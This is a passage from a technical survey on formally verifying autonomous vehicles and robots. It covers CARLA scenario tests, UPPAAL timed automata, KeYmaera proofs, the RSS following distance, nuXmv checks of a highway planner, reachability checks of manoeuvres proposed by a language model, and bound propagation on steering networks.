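Goyal and colleagues call each combination of two arrangements an abstract scenario. With eight cells around the car, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. They selected 144 of these, partly by leaving out mirror images. The checker found a trace for 142 of them within 1,000 seconds each and took up to 1,300 seconds for the other two. They turned each trace into 12 simulator runs by combining four kinds of weather with three starting positions for the other cars: level with the tested car, four metres behind it or four metres ahead. At five to ten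 minutes per run, the 1,728 runs for each agent take one machine 6 to 12 days.

The agent decides how to drive, so the intended scenario may not happen. After each run, a monitor checks whether the two arrangements occurred and whether the agent crashed or reached its goal 200 metres ahead. It counts only crashes with a vehicle in front.

| Agent | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the goal | Runs in which the scenario occurred | Abstract scenarios that occurred at least once | Of these, with a crash |
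|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 | 32 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 | 1 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 | 24 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 | 5 |

TCP crashed least, so a test that checked only for collisions would have ranked it first, but it missed its goal in 59 percent of the runs. It stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, much like the cautious car at the crossing.

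In one of InterFuser's crashes, at night in the rain, a car overtook on the left and moved in front of it. A second car then cut in from the right at close range. InterFuser had detected the first car correctly, but it kept accelerating as the second entered its lane, and it braked only after the impact. In the other three kinds of weather, the same abstract scenario ended without a crash.

Overall, though, weather made little difference to InterFuser. It had between 55 and 69 crashes in each kind of weather, with the most at clear noon, the easiest condition. The starting position mattered far more. The other cars started four metres behind the tested car in 160 of InterFuser's 253 crashes and 195 of TF++'s 228.

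Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable. The model treats cars as points and keeps those in the same lane more than seven metres apart. The simulated cars are about four metres long, which leaves roughly three metres between bumpers. Starting the other cars four metres further back can close that gap, so a car that changes lanes as planned may drive into the agent. To count such a crash against the agent, a tester would have to show that the agent could have braked in time.

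All four agents had ranked among the top six on the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, with TCP in third place. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) tested InterFuser and three other systems in critical configurations and also found large discrepancies with the Leaderboard. It attributes them to differences in how the tests are generated and how risk is assessed, so the ranking of driving agents depends considerably on the choice of tests.

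Even with InterFuser, fewer than half of the runs produced the intended scenario. The agent's speed varied by up to one metre per second, while the scripted cars drove fixed distances without reacting to it, so they were often in the wrong place. CARLA's scenario tool had no command for driving relative to the agent. The model assumed accelerations of at most 5.6 m/s² and braking of at most 4.6 m/s², but vehicles in CARLA reached 12 and 15 m/s². As a result, the scripted cars sometimes hit each other while changing lanes.

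## Adding real speeds, braking distances and time

The models described so far move the actors in jumps and check for a collision after each one, which works only if the jumps are short compared with the actors. To check a car at road speed, a model has to account for movement during each jump and for the time the car needs to react and brake.

### Collisions between ticks

Suppose a tick lasts 0.5 seconds and a car 4 metres long drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car covers 10 metres per tick. If it occupies the road from 0 to 4 metres at one tick, it occupies the road from 10 to 14 metres at the next. A pedestrian standing at 7 metres is in neither stretch, so the model reports no collision even though the car has driven over the pedestrian. The Grenoble perception model has the same problem when the car moves two cells at once.

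Shorter ticks help. With ticks of 0.2 seconds, each stretch begins where the last one ended, so the car can't jump over someone who is standing still. But a car going twice as fast needs ticks half as long, and every extra tick adds states.

The usual fix is to check whether the area the car sweeps between two ticks, here the road from 0 to 14 metres, overlaps the area the pedestrian sweeps in the same time. If it doesn't, the car and the pedestrian can't have touched between the ticks.

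This check is an over-approximation because it ignores when the car and the pedestrian were at each position. Suppose the pedestrian is at 13 metres, walking out of the car's path, and clears it after 0.1 seconds. The front of the car starts at 4 metres and takes 0.45 seconds to reach 13 metres. The swept areas overlap, so the checker reports a collision that can't happen. A proof that there is no collision remains valid for the continuous motion, but an engineer has to examine each reported collision, for example by replaying it with shorter ticks.

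Grids are still useful for planning on highways, where a car's lane and which car is ahead of it matter more than its exact position. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, and add that dividing space and time into steps often gives a conservative over-approximation. The pedestrian at 7 metres is an exception, because a model that only samples positions leaves out real collisions.

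### Clocks and differential equations

The clocks in UPPAAL's timed automata all advance at the same steady rate. An automaton's discrete states are called locations. An edge between two locations can reset clocks to zero, and it can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must hold before the automaton takes the edge. A location can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there.

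For a car that needs between two and three seconds to stop, the modeller resets a clock c when the car enters the location "braking". The invariant c ≤ 3 forces the car to leave that location within three seconds, and the guard c ≥ 2 on the edge to "stopped" prevents it from leaving before two seconds have passed. The checker covers every stopping time between those limits.

A clock has infinitely many possible values, so UPPAAL stores sets of clock values described by inequalities, such as 2 ≤ c ≤ 3, instead of listing every state. The guards and invariants compare clocks only with fixed numbers, so UPPAAL needs to distinguish only finitely many of these sets, and an exhaustive search still ends.

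Clocks can't describe a position or a speed, because these don't change at a fixed rate. A hybrid automaton removes this restriction by giving each location its own differential equations. Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, model a self-driving wheel loader in this way. Its position (x, y) and heading θ follow

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = ω,

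where v is the speed, ω is the rate of turning and the prime means "rate of change". The automaton has four locations, for standing still, accelerating, driving at constant speed and slowing down, and each sets a different rule for v. The price of this realism was that they could check the model only statistically, not exhaustively.

Model checking of hybrid systems with nonlinear motion is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer for every such system in finite time, however fast the computer is. A program may still succeed on a particular system, or on a simpler system that over-approximates it.

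### From curved motion to sampled straight lines

Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues (2021) over-approximate in *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*. Their vehicle's planner produces a list of waypoints, and the straight lines between them form a reference path. The vehicle can't change its heading instantly, so it drives a curve that stays near this path rather than following it exactly. The method replaces this curve in two steps.

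The first step bounds the distance between the curve and the reference path. It requires a Lyapunov function for the tracking error. This is a quantity that measures how far the vehicle is from where it should be, and that the vehicle's controller keeps from growing. An earlier result by Fan and others then gives a distance L that the error never exceeds. The real vehicle reaches its goal without a collision if

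- the reference path passes through a point in the goal area that is at least L from the area's edge,
- the reference path stays more than L away from every fixed obstacle, and
- the stretch of it around the vehicle's current position stays more than L away from the corresponding stretch of every moving obstacle's path.

The exact equations of motion no longer matter, since L accounts for them. But checking the reference path is still undecidable, so the second step samples it at regular intervals of ε seconds. L is now the sum of the vehicle's error bound and the smallest error bound of any moving obstacle. If V is the highest speed of any obstacle, the theorem requires

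ε ≤ L / V.

The checker compares the obstacles with the whole line that the vehicle covers between two samples, so the vehicle can't pass through an obstacle undetected. It checks a moving obstacle's position only at the samples, but the obstacle travels at most L between them, which is too short a distance to cross the vehicle's safety zone.

The condition is harder to meet when obstacles are fast. If L is half a metre, the sampling interval can be 0.25 seconds for a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s, but only 0.025 seconds for a car at 20 m/s.

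The published proof of the second step has a small gap. It assumes that an obstacle more than L from the vehicle's line at both samples, but within L at some point in between, must have crossed the line. The obstacle could also have passed the end of the line. Suppose L is 1 metre, and an obstacle passes 0.9 metres beyond the end, moving from half a metre on one side to half a metre on the other. Its distance from the end is √(0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.03 metres at both samples but only 0.9 metres halfway. An obstacle still can't come closer than about 0.87 L without being within L at one of the samples. Requiring a distance of 1.12 L at the samples would close the gap.

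Both steps can cause false alarms. The vehicle may stay much closer to its reference path than L, so a path that fails the check isn't necessarily dangerous.

### Bugs in a collision-avoidance algorithm

Gu and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm that steers by imaginary forces, one pulling the vehicle towards its reference path and another pushing it away from fixed obstacles. The algorithm treats moving objects as magnets whose strength grows with their speed, so that they deflect each other when they come close. The model consists of timed automata in UPPAAL STRATEGO, a version of UPPAAL that can call C code during the search, so the checker could run the algorithm itself instead of a description of it.

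The original algorithm failed in every scenario, and the counterexamples showed two causes. When the obstacle was slower than the vehicle, the magnetic force sometimes pulled them together. When they met head-on, the force acted along their line of travel, so the vehicle could only back away. Once it was far enough away, it turned round towards its next waypoint, met the obstacle again and backed away. It repeated this until it stopped at the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it.

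Gu and colleagues reversed the force in the first case and made the vehicle turn slightly in the second. The table shows the improved version's results.

| Scenario | Travel time | Moving obstacles | Possible obstacle speeds | States searched for a collision | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 547,617 | 2.7 s | No collision |
| 2, with more waypoints | 25 | 1 | 1 | 411,747 | 1.8 s | No collision |
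| 3 | 85 | 1 | 1 | 3,222,290 | 15.3 s | No collision |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 12,317,809 | 1 min | No collision |
| 5 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 1,398,011 | 7.6 s | Collision |

The last search was short because it stopped at the first collision. The separate check that the vehicle always arrives covered 227 million states and took 43 minutes, which gives a better idea of how much computation a second obstacle adds. The vehicle passed that check despite the collision because, in the model, it can keep driving afterwards.

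In the third scenario, the researchers divided the journey into three phases and checked them one after another. The largest phase had 1.5 million of the 3.2 million states, so this roughly halved the number of states the checker had to hold at once.

The four passes depend on restrictions on the obstacle. It must keep its course for several sampling periods before changing it. It also can't first appear too close for the vehicle to avoid, which excludes cases such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

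### Speed bounds, message delays and games

An older model shows how a result can depend on a single assumed number. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, modelled a delivery robot in UPPAAL. Each time the obstacle moves, it picks any speed up to a maximum. The robot brakes or changes lanes when the distance between them falls to

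d = v · t + v_max · t + b,

where v is the robot's speed, t is the time it needs to stop, v_max is the highest speed it expects of the obstacle, and b is a buffer for outdated position data. For a robot that moves at 1 m/s and stops within 1 second, an obstacle at up to 1.5 m/s and a buffer of 0.3 metres, d is 2.8 metres. The first term is generous, since a robot that brakes evenly covers only half that distance.

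The robot is passively safe if v_max is at least the obstacle's true maximum speed. If the obstacle can go faster, the robot brakes too late. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore added a monitor that checks for faster obstacles while the robot drives and puts the robot into a safe state when it detects one. The monitor can react only after it has detected an obstacle moving faster than v_max, and by then the obstacle may already be too close.

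When cars coordinate by radio, timing also matters because a message may arrive after the situation has changed. *VerifCar* (Arcile, Devillers and Klaudel, 2020) models communicating cars as timed automata and checks every combination of message delay, reaction delay and order of events. It can also inject faults to test how well a decision policy handles them. The method suits critical situations with few vehicles, such as overtaking, merging or a roundabout.

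Researchers can also use a timed automaton to find a safe way of driving instead of checking a given one. In a timed game, one player controls the edges that represent the car's possible actions, and an opponent controls the edges that represent whatever the car can't control. UPPAAL searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the opponent does. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) automatically converts road scenarios from the CommonRoad collection, many of them recorded in real traffic, into such games.

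They tested ten scenarios on a laptop, and UPPAAL found a safe strategy for each in under 30 seconds. To keep the models small, they limited the driving time to ten units and started the car near its goal. The search time grew exponentially with the number of time steps, so the results don't extend to long journeys. The strategies also allow every safe action, including waiting at an empty junction until time runs out. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour by trial and error, to find a fast route among the safe actions.

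### Proofs that cover every speed at once

Each of these searches covers only particular numbers, so a new maximum speed requires a new search. A theorem prover can work with symbols instead. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the prover KeYmaera to show that a broad class of controllers is safe for all values of the speeds, accelerations and reaction times in the model.

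They write the model as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary programming steps with differential equations. A much simplified example is a car that drives straight towards a wall:

```
( ( brake  ∪  ( ?enough_room ; accelerate ) ) ;
  drive for at most ε seconds )*
```

∪ stands for a free choice, the question mark for a condition that must hold, the semicolon for "and then", and the star for any number of repetitions. The property to prove is `[program] no collision`, which means that no run of the program ends in a collision. The square brackets have the same meaning as in MCL.

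The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, and b the rate at which the car brakes. The car needs v²/2b to stop, so the invariant is

v²/2b ≤ d.

While the car brakes, both sides shrink at the same rate, v, and the inequality stays true until the car has stopped. If the car accelerates at rate a for ε seconds, it uses up vε + aε²/2 of the distance and reaches the speed v + aε. It may therefore accelerate only if

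d ≥ vε + aε²/2 + (v + aε)²/2b.

With this condition as `enough_room`, neither choice can break the invariant, so the car never hits the wall. The argument covers every speed and any number of repetitions without listing individual states.

Mitsch and colleagues model robots that drive along curves in two dimensions, among obstacles that may move in any way up to a known maximum speed. Their proof of passive safety assumes nothing else about the obstacles. They also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which requires a robot to stop only where it leaves each obstacle enough room to brake. This requires knowing how hard the obstacle can brake and how quickly it reacts. A fourth notion, after static, passive and passive friendly safety, covers robots that can't see in every direction. It makes them responsible for collisions at the front and sides but not from behind.

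The extended safety proofs cover inaccurate sensors and imperfect steering and braking. Other proofs show that safe robots can still reach waypoints and pass intersections.

This kind of proof takes human effort because someone has to find the invariant, and a failed attempt doesn't usually produce a sequence of moves that leads to a crash. Gu and colleagues cite their counterexamples as an advantage over such proofs, with some justification, since those counterexamples led directly to the two repairs.

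### The RSS following distance

The condition for accelerating towards a wall reappears, with one more term, in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The wall is now another car, which needs some distance to stop as well. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

d_RSS = [ v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max ]₊

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the highest acceleration, b_min is the rate at which the rear car will at least brake, and b_max is the rate at which the front car can at most brake. The bracket with the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

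Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 1 second, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². Then

d_RSS = 20 + 1.5 + 23²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 62.6 metres.

The formula allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. After one second, the rear car has covered 21.5 metres and the front car 16, so the gap has shrunk to 57.1 metres. The rear car is now driving at 23 m/s and needs 66.1 metres to stop, while the front car is driving at 12 m/s and needs 9 metres. The difference of 57.1 metres equals the remaining gap, so the rear car stops just as it reaches the front car's bumper. Any smaller starting distance would have led to a crash.

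*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalised published equations and driving policies for cars on a straight road and found inconsistencies in them. It also reported that no automatic verification tool of the time could express the problem.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff found in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* that the original pencil-and-paper proof of RSS was faulty too. According to the proof, if the front car is ahead at the start and end of a reaction interval, and the rear car brakes throughout, the cars can't have collided in between. They drew position curves that satisfy these conditions and still cross twice, so checking only the start and end can miss a collision, just as checking only at the ticks of a time grid can.

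The theorem itself was true, and they proved it in the proof assistant Isabelle. Their model uses CSP, a process calculus, so it is structured like the LNT models. Each car is a process that picks any acceleration its driving strategy allows. Another process picks the time until the next common snapshot, which can be any length shorter than the reaction time. Both choices range over infinitely many real numbers, so an enumerative checker couldn't list them all.

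A car may choose any acceleration within its limits as long as it keeps at least d_RSS, but must brake at b_min or harder if it is closer. The invariant is that the distance always exceeds the difference between the two cars' braking distances. For two cars at 20 m/s, with braking distances of 50 and 25 metres, that difference is 25 metres. The proof takes about 700 lines, and another 100 extend it to any number of cars in a lane. A version for sideways distances, which the original paper had presented as straightforward, required 64 cases.

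The formal proof also led to a shorter safe distance. A car can measure its own acceleration, so it needn't assume the highest possible value. If the rear car in the example holds its speed, a becomes zero and the required distance falls from 62.6 to 45 metres. Crisafulli and colleagues proved that this shorter distance is also safe. A faster reaction reduces the distance even more, with the original formula giving about 26 metres for a reaction time of 0.03 seconds, which they consider typical of an automated system.

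They state the assumptions of RSS more openly than most:

- Every car knows the exact position, speed and acceleration of all the others.
- Every car carries out its chosen acceleration exactly.
- No car mistakes one kind of road user for another.
- Everyone follows the same strategy.
- Everyone stays in lane.

The fourth assumption is the main difference from the robot proofs by Mitsch and colleagues, in which obstacles may move in any way below a certain speed. With this assumption, the RSS theorem rules out all collisions, whereas a passively safe robot may still be hit after it has stopped. But human drivers don't follow RSS, so the theorem describes a road on which every vehicle is automated and works perfectly.

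### Reachability analysis while driving

A proof made in advance has to cover every situation the car might meet. Alternatively, the car can check only the next few seconds from its current situation and repeat the check as it drives. This technique, called reachability analysis, computes the sets of positions and speeds that vehicles can reach.

A recent example is SanDRA (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a system built to make driving decisions by large language models safe. A language model receives a description of the traffic and returns a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". SanDRA checks them in order and accepts the first one that passes.

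SanDRA computes all the ground that each other vehicle could occupy at each future moment, rather than predicting a single path. The calculation uses a maximum acceleration and the traffic rules that SanDRA assumes others obey. These areas grow quickly. At the maximum acceleration used in the simulations, 12 m/s², a vehicle could be up to 6t² metres from where a constant speed would have taken it after t seconds. That is 15 metres after 1.6 seconds and 54 metres after 3 seconds, before any limit on top speed. Lin and colleagues therefore looked only 1.6 seconds ahead when they used these sets, compared with 3 seconds when they used the most likely path.

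The tool then computes which states the car itself can reach during the manoeuvre without touching any of those areas. If there are none at some time step, the tool rejects the manoeuvre. In one test, the car was approaching a junction and had been instructed to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, which the tool rejected because the car ahead left no reachable states after 2.4 seconds. The tool also rejected the second choice, but accepted the third, which was to slow down in the same lane.

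SanDRA overestimates both where others might go and where the car itself can go. The first overestimate can only make the car more cautious. The second makes it too optimistic, because a real car may be unable to reach some of the remaining states. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre is unsafe, but a non-empty set doesn't prove that it is safe, because a planner still has to find an actual path through the remaining states.

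For this reason, and because the check looks only a short way ahead, the car always keeps a fail-safe plan. The plan ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as following the car ahead under a cruise controller that has been proved correct. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the car carries out the plan.

Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA on a simulated highway in three settings that differed in traffic density and number of lanes, with 30 runs of six seconds in each. They compared it with DiLu, a driving agent that also uses a language model but has no formal check.

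| Method | Traffic rules included in the check | Runs without a collision, by setting | Time steps spent on fail-safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | No check | 93%, 53%, 77% | – |
| SanDRA, most likely path of others | No | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely path of others | Yes | 100%, 97%, 100% | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions of others | No | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all possible positions of others | Yes | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26–27% |

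The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which apply the same check to the same language model's proposals. The car crashed in up to a quarter of the runs when the check covered only the likely behaviour of other road users, and in none when it covered everything they could do. In the lightest traffic, the car travelled 114 metres in both cases. Adding the traffic rules reduced this to 86 metres, mainly because many runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it had to brake first.

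The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o, the larger of the language models tested, took 5.6 seconds to make its suggestions. The check is therefore fast enough for road use, but the simulator made its task easier. SanDRA received exact positions, and the surrounding cars followed a standard driver model that kept them within the assumed limits. On a real road, sensors would have to supply the positions, and a vehicle that broke the assumed rules could leave the area computed for it. Lin and colleagues have yet to try the system on a research vehicle.

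## Checking the driving software itself

A hand-written model describes what the modeller thinks the car's software does. The LNT route search that ignores occupied streets, for example, is a fault in the model, and a real car runs different code with its own faults. To find those, an engineer has to check the program itself or establish how closely a model matches it.

### Translating a highway planner

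König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, reported in 2024 on a planner that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing for automated highway driving. The planner decides when the car should accelerate, brake or change lanes, and a separate program works out the exact path. The checked part, which decides on changes to the faster lane, has more than 1,000 lines of C++. The developers kept changing the code, so a hand-written model would soon have been out of date. Instead, a chain of tools generates a new model from each version:

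1. A parser translates the C++ code into K2, a small language designed for verification.
2. The model checker Kratos2 translates K2 into SMV, the input language of nuXmv.
3. Another program connects the result to a model of the surrounding traffic, which König and colleagues wrote by hand in SMV. Comments in the C++ code specify which variables match, for example that the planner's `agent.v` is the traffic model's `ego.v`.
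4. nuXmv checks the combined model.

After everyday changes to the code, developers without experience in model checking could update these comments themselves.

The combined model consists of a set of variables X, a formula I(X) for the initial states, and a formula T(X, X′) that relates each state to its possible successors. In simplified form, a statement such as `if (gap > 30) change = true;` becomes

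(gap > 30 → change′) ∧ (gap ≤ 30 → change′ = change).

The road has no end, so distances have no upper limit and the model has infinitely many states. nuXmv can't list them. It uses a solver that determines whether a formula with arithmetic in it has a solution. To look for a collision after k steps, it can ask for a solution of

I(X₀) ∧ T(X₀, X₁) ∧ … ∧ T(Xₖ₋₁, Xₖ) ∧ collision(Xₖ).

A solution gives the value of every variable at every step, so it is a complete counterexample. A bounded search tries increasing values of k, so it can find a collision but cannot rule out one that takes more steps than it has checked. An unbounded search also looks for an invariant, like the braking condition in the previous section, that would rule out collisions after any number of steps.

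### Traffic that leaves the car a way out

The traffic model has three straight lanes in one direction. Once per second, the model gives each car except the tested one a whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s², and that car may begin a lane change. It signals first and then crosses the line, and it can abort at either stage. The checker also tries different durations for each stage, including lane changes much rougher than real ones usually are. The tested car always has the exact positions of the others, and its controls work perfectly.

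The property, called `!blamable_crash`, requires that the self-driving car's outline never overlap the outline of a car in front. Collisions from behind don't count. The other cars must always leave the self-driving car able to avoid a crash by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². König and colleagues used nuXmv to prove that their traffic model satisfies this rule.

Unlike an ordinary counterexample, one from this model always contains a bad decision by the planner, because the car could have prevented the collision.

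### Two blind spots in the planner

nuXmv found two faults, both connected with how the planner keeps track of traffic. For its own lane and each neighbouring lane, it considers only the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind.

The first fault appears when the car directly ahead leaves the lane while another car, further ahead, brakes hard. The planner considers only the nearer car, which is pulling away, so the tested car accelerates. In the last second of the counterexample, the car further ahead brakes from 8 m/s to a standstill, while the tested car speeds up from 9 to 11 m/s and hits it. Tracking any fixed number of cars wouldn't be enough, because they could all leave the lane just before reaching another car that is standing still. The tested car has to keep enough distance to stop even then.

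In the second counterexample, the car decides to move into the middle lane, which looks free, and signals for two seconds before it starts. Meanwhile, another car moves into the middle lane from the far side. The planner doesn't consider cars two lanes away, so it carries on and the two cars collide. The planner could avoid this collision by cancelling lane changes more readily or by tracking cars that are crossing into the neighbouring lane.

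A counterexample could also result from an error in the translation or from unrealistic traffic. König and colleagues therefore replayed both sequences in a simulator with the full driving software and confirmed the faults. They concede that ordinary testing would also have found these faults, but with considerably more effort.

In practice, nuXmv kept returning essentially the same counterexample until someone fixed the fault. König and colleagues got both counterexamples from one version of the planner only because they had prohibited lane changes in one of the checks.

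### How far the planner check is from a proof

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 min | 30 s |
| 2 | up to about 1 min | 1 to 7 h |
| 3 | up to about 2 min | 16.6 h |
| 4 | up to about 2 min | 5.7 days |
| 5 | up to about 5 min | not reported |
| 10 | 19.6 min | not reported |

The project allowed about two minutes for a check on every code change and about four hours for a nightly check, so bounded searches fit easily into daily work. The unbounded times understate how long those searches can take, because they leave out runs that never finished, and with three or four other cars some ran for days or weeks. The planner being checked also had known faults, so the times measure how long nuXmv took to find a collision. Proving that a correct planner avoids collisions could take longer.

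König and colleagues write that their main purpose is "not (yet) to provide arguments for absolute correctness" but to cover more unsafe situations than test drives and simulation do. They did obtain a proof for a much smaller program, a mock planner of about 100 lines that they wrote because they couldn't publish the real code. The mock planner had the same two faults, and after they repaired them, nuXmv proved that the planner never causes the kind of crash the property describes.

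They consider it unclear what such a proof would mean for a real car. The proof would apply if the traffic model were an over-approximation of real traffic and the translation were correct. The rough lane changes help meet the first condition, but the assumption of perfect sensing works against it, because a real car can overlook another vehicle. It is also unclear whether one-second steps are short enough.

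### Comparing a controller with a verified model

A controller turns the planner's path into steering and acceleration commands. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, published in October 2026, deals with the controller in Autoware. It proves properties of a simpler model, not a translation of the code, and then checks whether recordings of the real program stay within what the model allows.

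At each step, the model's controller picks any curvature k for the car's path and any acceleration, subject to certain constraints. The main one keeps the path close to the next waypoint. For a waypoint x metres ahead and y metres to the left, the exact arc has curvature 2y/(x² + y²). With a tolerance of ε metres, the model accepts any k for which

|k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.

Suppose the waypoint is 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and ε is 0.2 metres. The exact arc has a radius of 50.5 metres, and the model accepts any radius between about 42 and 63 metres. Other constraints ensure that the car has enough distance left to reach the right speed.

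The study proves two properties of this model in KeYmaera X:

- **Safety.** However the controller chooses among the permitted values, the car stays within the permitted band around the arc. Whenever it is less than ε from the waypoint, its speed is in the target range.
- **Liveness.** As long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations takes it to within ε of the waypoint at the right speed.

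The liveness property says only that a suitable sequence exists. Autoware might still choose another one.

For the comparison, Autoware drove 163 routes on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, once in a simple simulator and once in AWSIM, which models the vehicle's physics in more detail. A script cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each ending when the car reached or passed a particular waypoint, and checked the constraints at every step. These are the results for tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s:

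| Windows in which | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| the starting conditions didn't hold | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| all constraints held and the car reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| all constraints held and the car missed it | 0% | 0% |
| a constraint failed and the car reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| a constraint failed and the car missed it | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row stayed at zero for all 42 tolerance combinations in the study. Tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s fitted Autoware's behaviour best. Seven routes in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recording because planning or control failed, and the percentages exclude them.

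The safety proof applies to a recorded stretch of driving if the constraints held throughout it. It doesn't guarantee that the constraints will hold on the next drive. The script could run fast enough to check them while the car is moving, but so far it has only processed recordings.

The study leaves collision avoidance to future work, but the measured accuracy suggests a plausible size for the error bound L in the straight-line method of the previous section. Only a proof about the controller could establish that the error never exceeds L.

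### Searching before each manoeuvre

A model checker can also be part of the program that drives. *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a small wheeled robot with a built-in model checker, a laser scanner and a Raspberry Pi computer. An earlier attempt with SPIN and a simulated car was too slow because compiling a model took about three seconds, although checking it took only 20 milliseconds. The robot avoids this delay because its search algorithm is part of its own code.

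The robot drives straight ahead until an obstacle comes into view. It then fills in a model of 15 states from the latest scan and looks for a way around. In the extended version of 2025, *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, it considers plans of two to four steps, shortest first where possible:

- Turn left or right by 90 degrees and drive on.
- If there is too little room on both sides, turn twice in the same direction and go back.
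- Otherwise, turn, drive a short distance, turn again and drive on.

Like VIVAS, the robot gets what it wants by trying to prove that it is impossible. The property is

¬(safe U (safe ∧ horizon)),

where U means "until" and "horizon" marks states from which the robot can drive straight on with no known obstacle ahead. The formula thus claims that no sequence of safe states leads to such a state. A counterexample is a plan that does, and the robot carries it out.

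The plan is safe if the obstacles stay where they are, the sensor noise stays within a known bound and the robot turns accurately enough. Turning back relies on the way the robot came still being clear. SanDRA's reachability analysis, by contrast, allows for moving vehicles.

The 2025 study compares the planning robot with a simpler version that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each version made 45 runs in a cul-de-sac. The simpler one collided three times and the planning one never did. If both were equally likely to collide, the simpler version would still have had all three collisions about one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence. The planning robot also took significantly shorter routes out.

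Each version then drove around a larger enclosure twice, for five minutes each time. The simpler version collided six times across the two drives and was stuck in a cul-de-sac for 89 seconds of one and 79 seconds of the other. The planning version had no collisions and never got stuck, but it once needed three plans in a row to turn away from the cul-de-sac, so it might get trapped elsewhere.

Planning never took longer than 22 milliseconds, and the search itself used less than 400 bytes of memory. The scanner delivers about five scans per second, so the robot can finish a plan well before the next scan arrives. Planning is this fast because the model is tiny and only the robot moves in it. The robot also has no destination. In preliminary attempts to add one, errors in the robot's estimate of its own position built up, and the method became unreliable.

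### Bounding the output of a steering network

The behaviour of a neural network that steers from camera images depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, not on rules a person could read. König and colleagues say their tools could in principle translate a network written in C++, but they consider the computation infeasible.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used a checking method designed for neural networks. They trained four small networks in the CARLA driving simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from images in clear weather, and the other also learned from images in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks only steer, while a separate controller holds the car at 20 miles per hour. The check involves no obstacles.

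The method, called bound propagation, calculates how far the network's output can vary when its input varies within a given set. Most of the network's units compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. If z lies between −1 and 3, the unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The algorithm CROWN bounds the output between two straight lines, for example 0 from below and 0.75(z + 1) from above. The lines preserve some of the relation between input and output, so the error grows more slowly from layer to layer than with ranges alone. The final range may be too wide, but it includes every steering command that the network can give for inputs in the set.

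The set has to describe bad weather. At each position along the road, Ghalan and colleagues rendered one clear image and one in fog, for example, and considered all blends of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1.

They divided the range of s into 16 parts and calculated bounds for each part. A blend of two images isn't necessarily what a camera would record. For instance, the average of a daytime image and a night image may not look like dusk.

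They then needed a limit for the steering error. A car with speed v and wheelbase L that holds a steering error Δδ for T seconds drifts sideways by about

v²T²Δδ / 2L.

The limit is about 0.84 degrees when T is 1.85 seconds and the car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. Ghalan and colleagues certify a network for a road and a type of weather if the weather changes the network's steering by no more than this on average over the whole route. The strength of the weather may differ from one position to the next. The table compares the certificates with the results of three laps that the networks drove in full-strength weather.

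| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
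| Arterial | All conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

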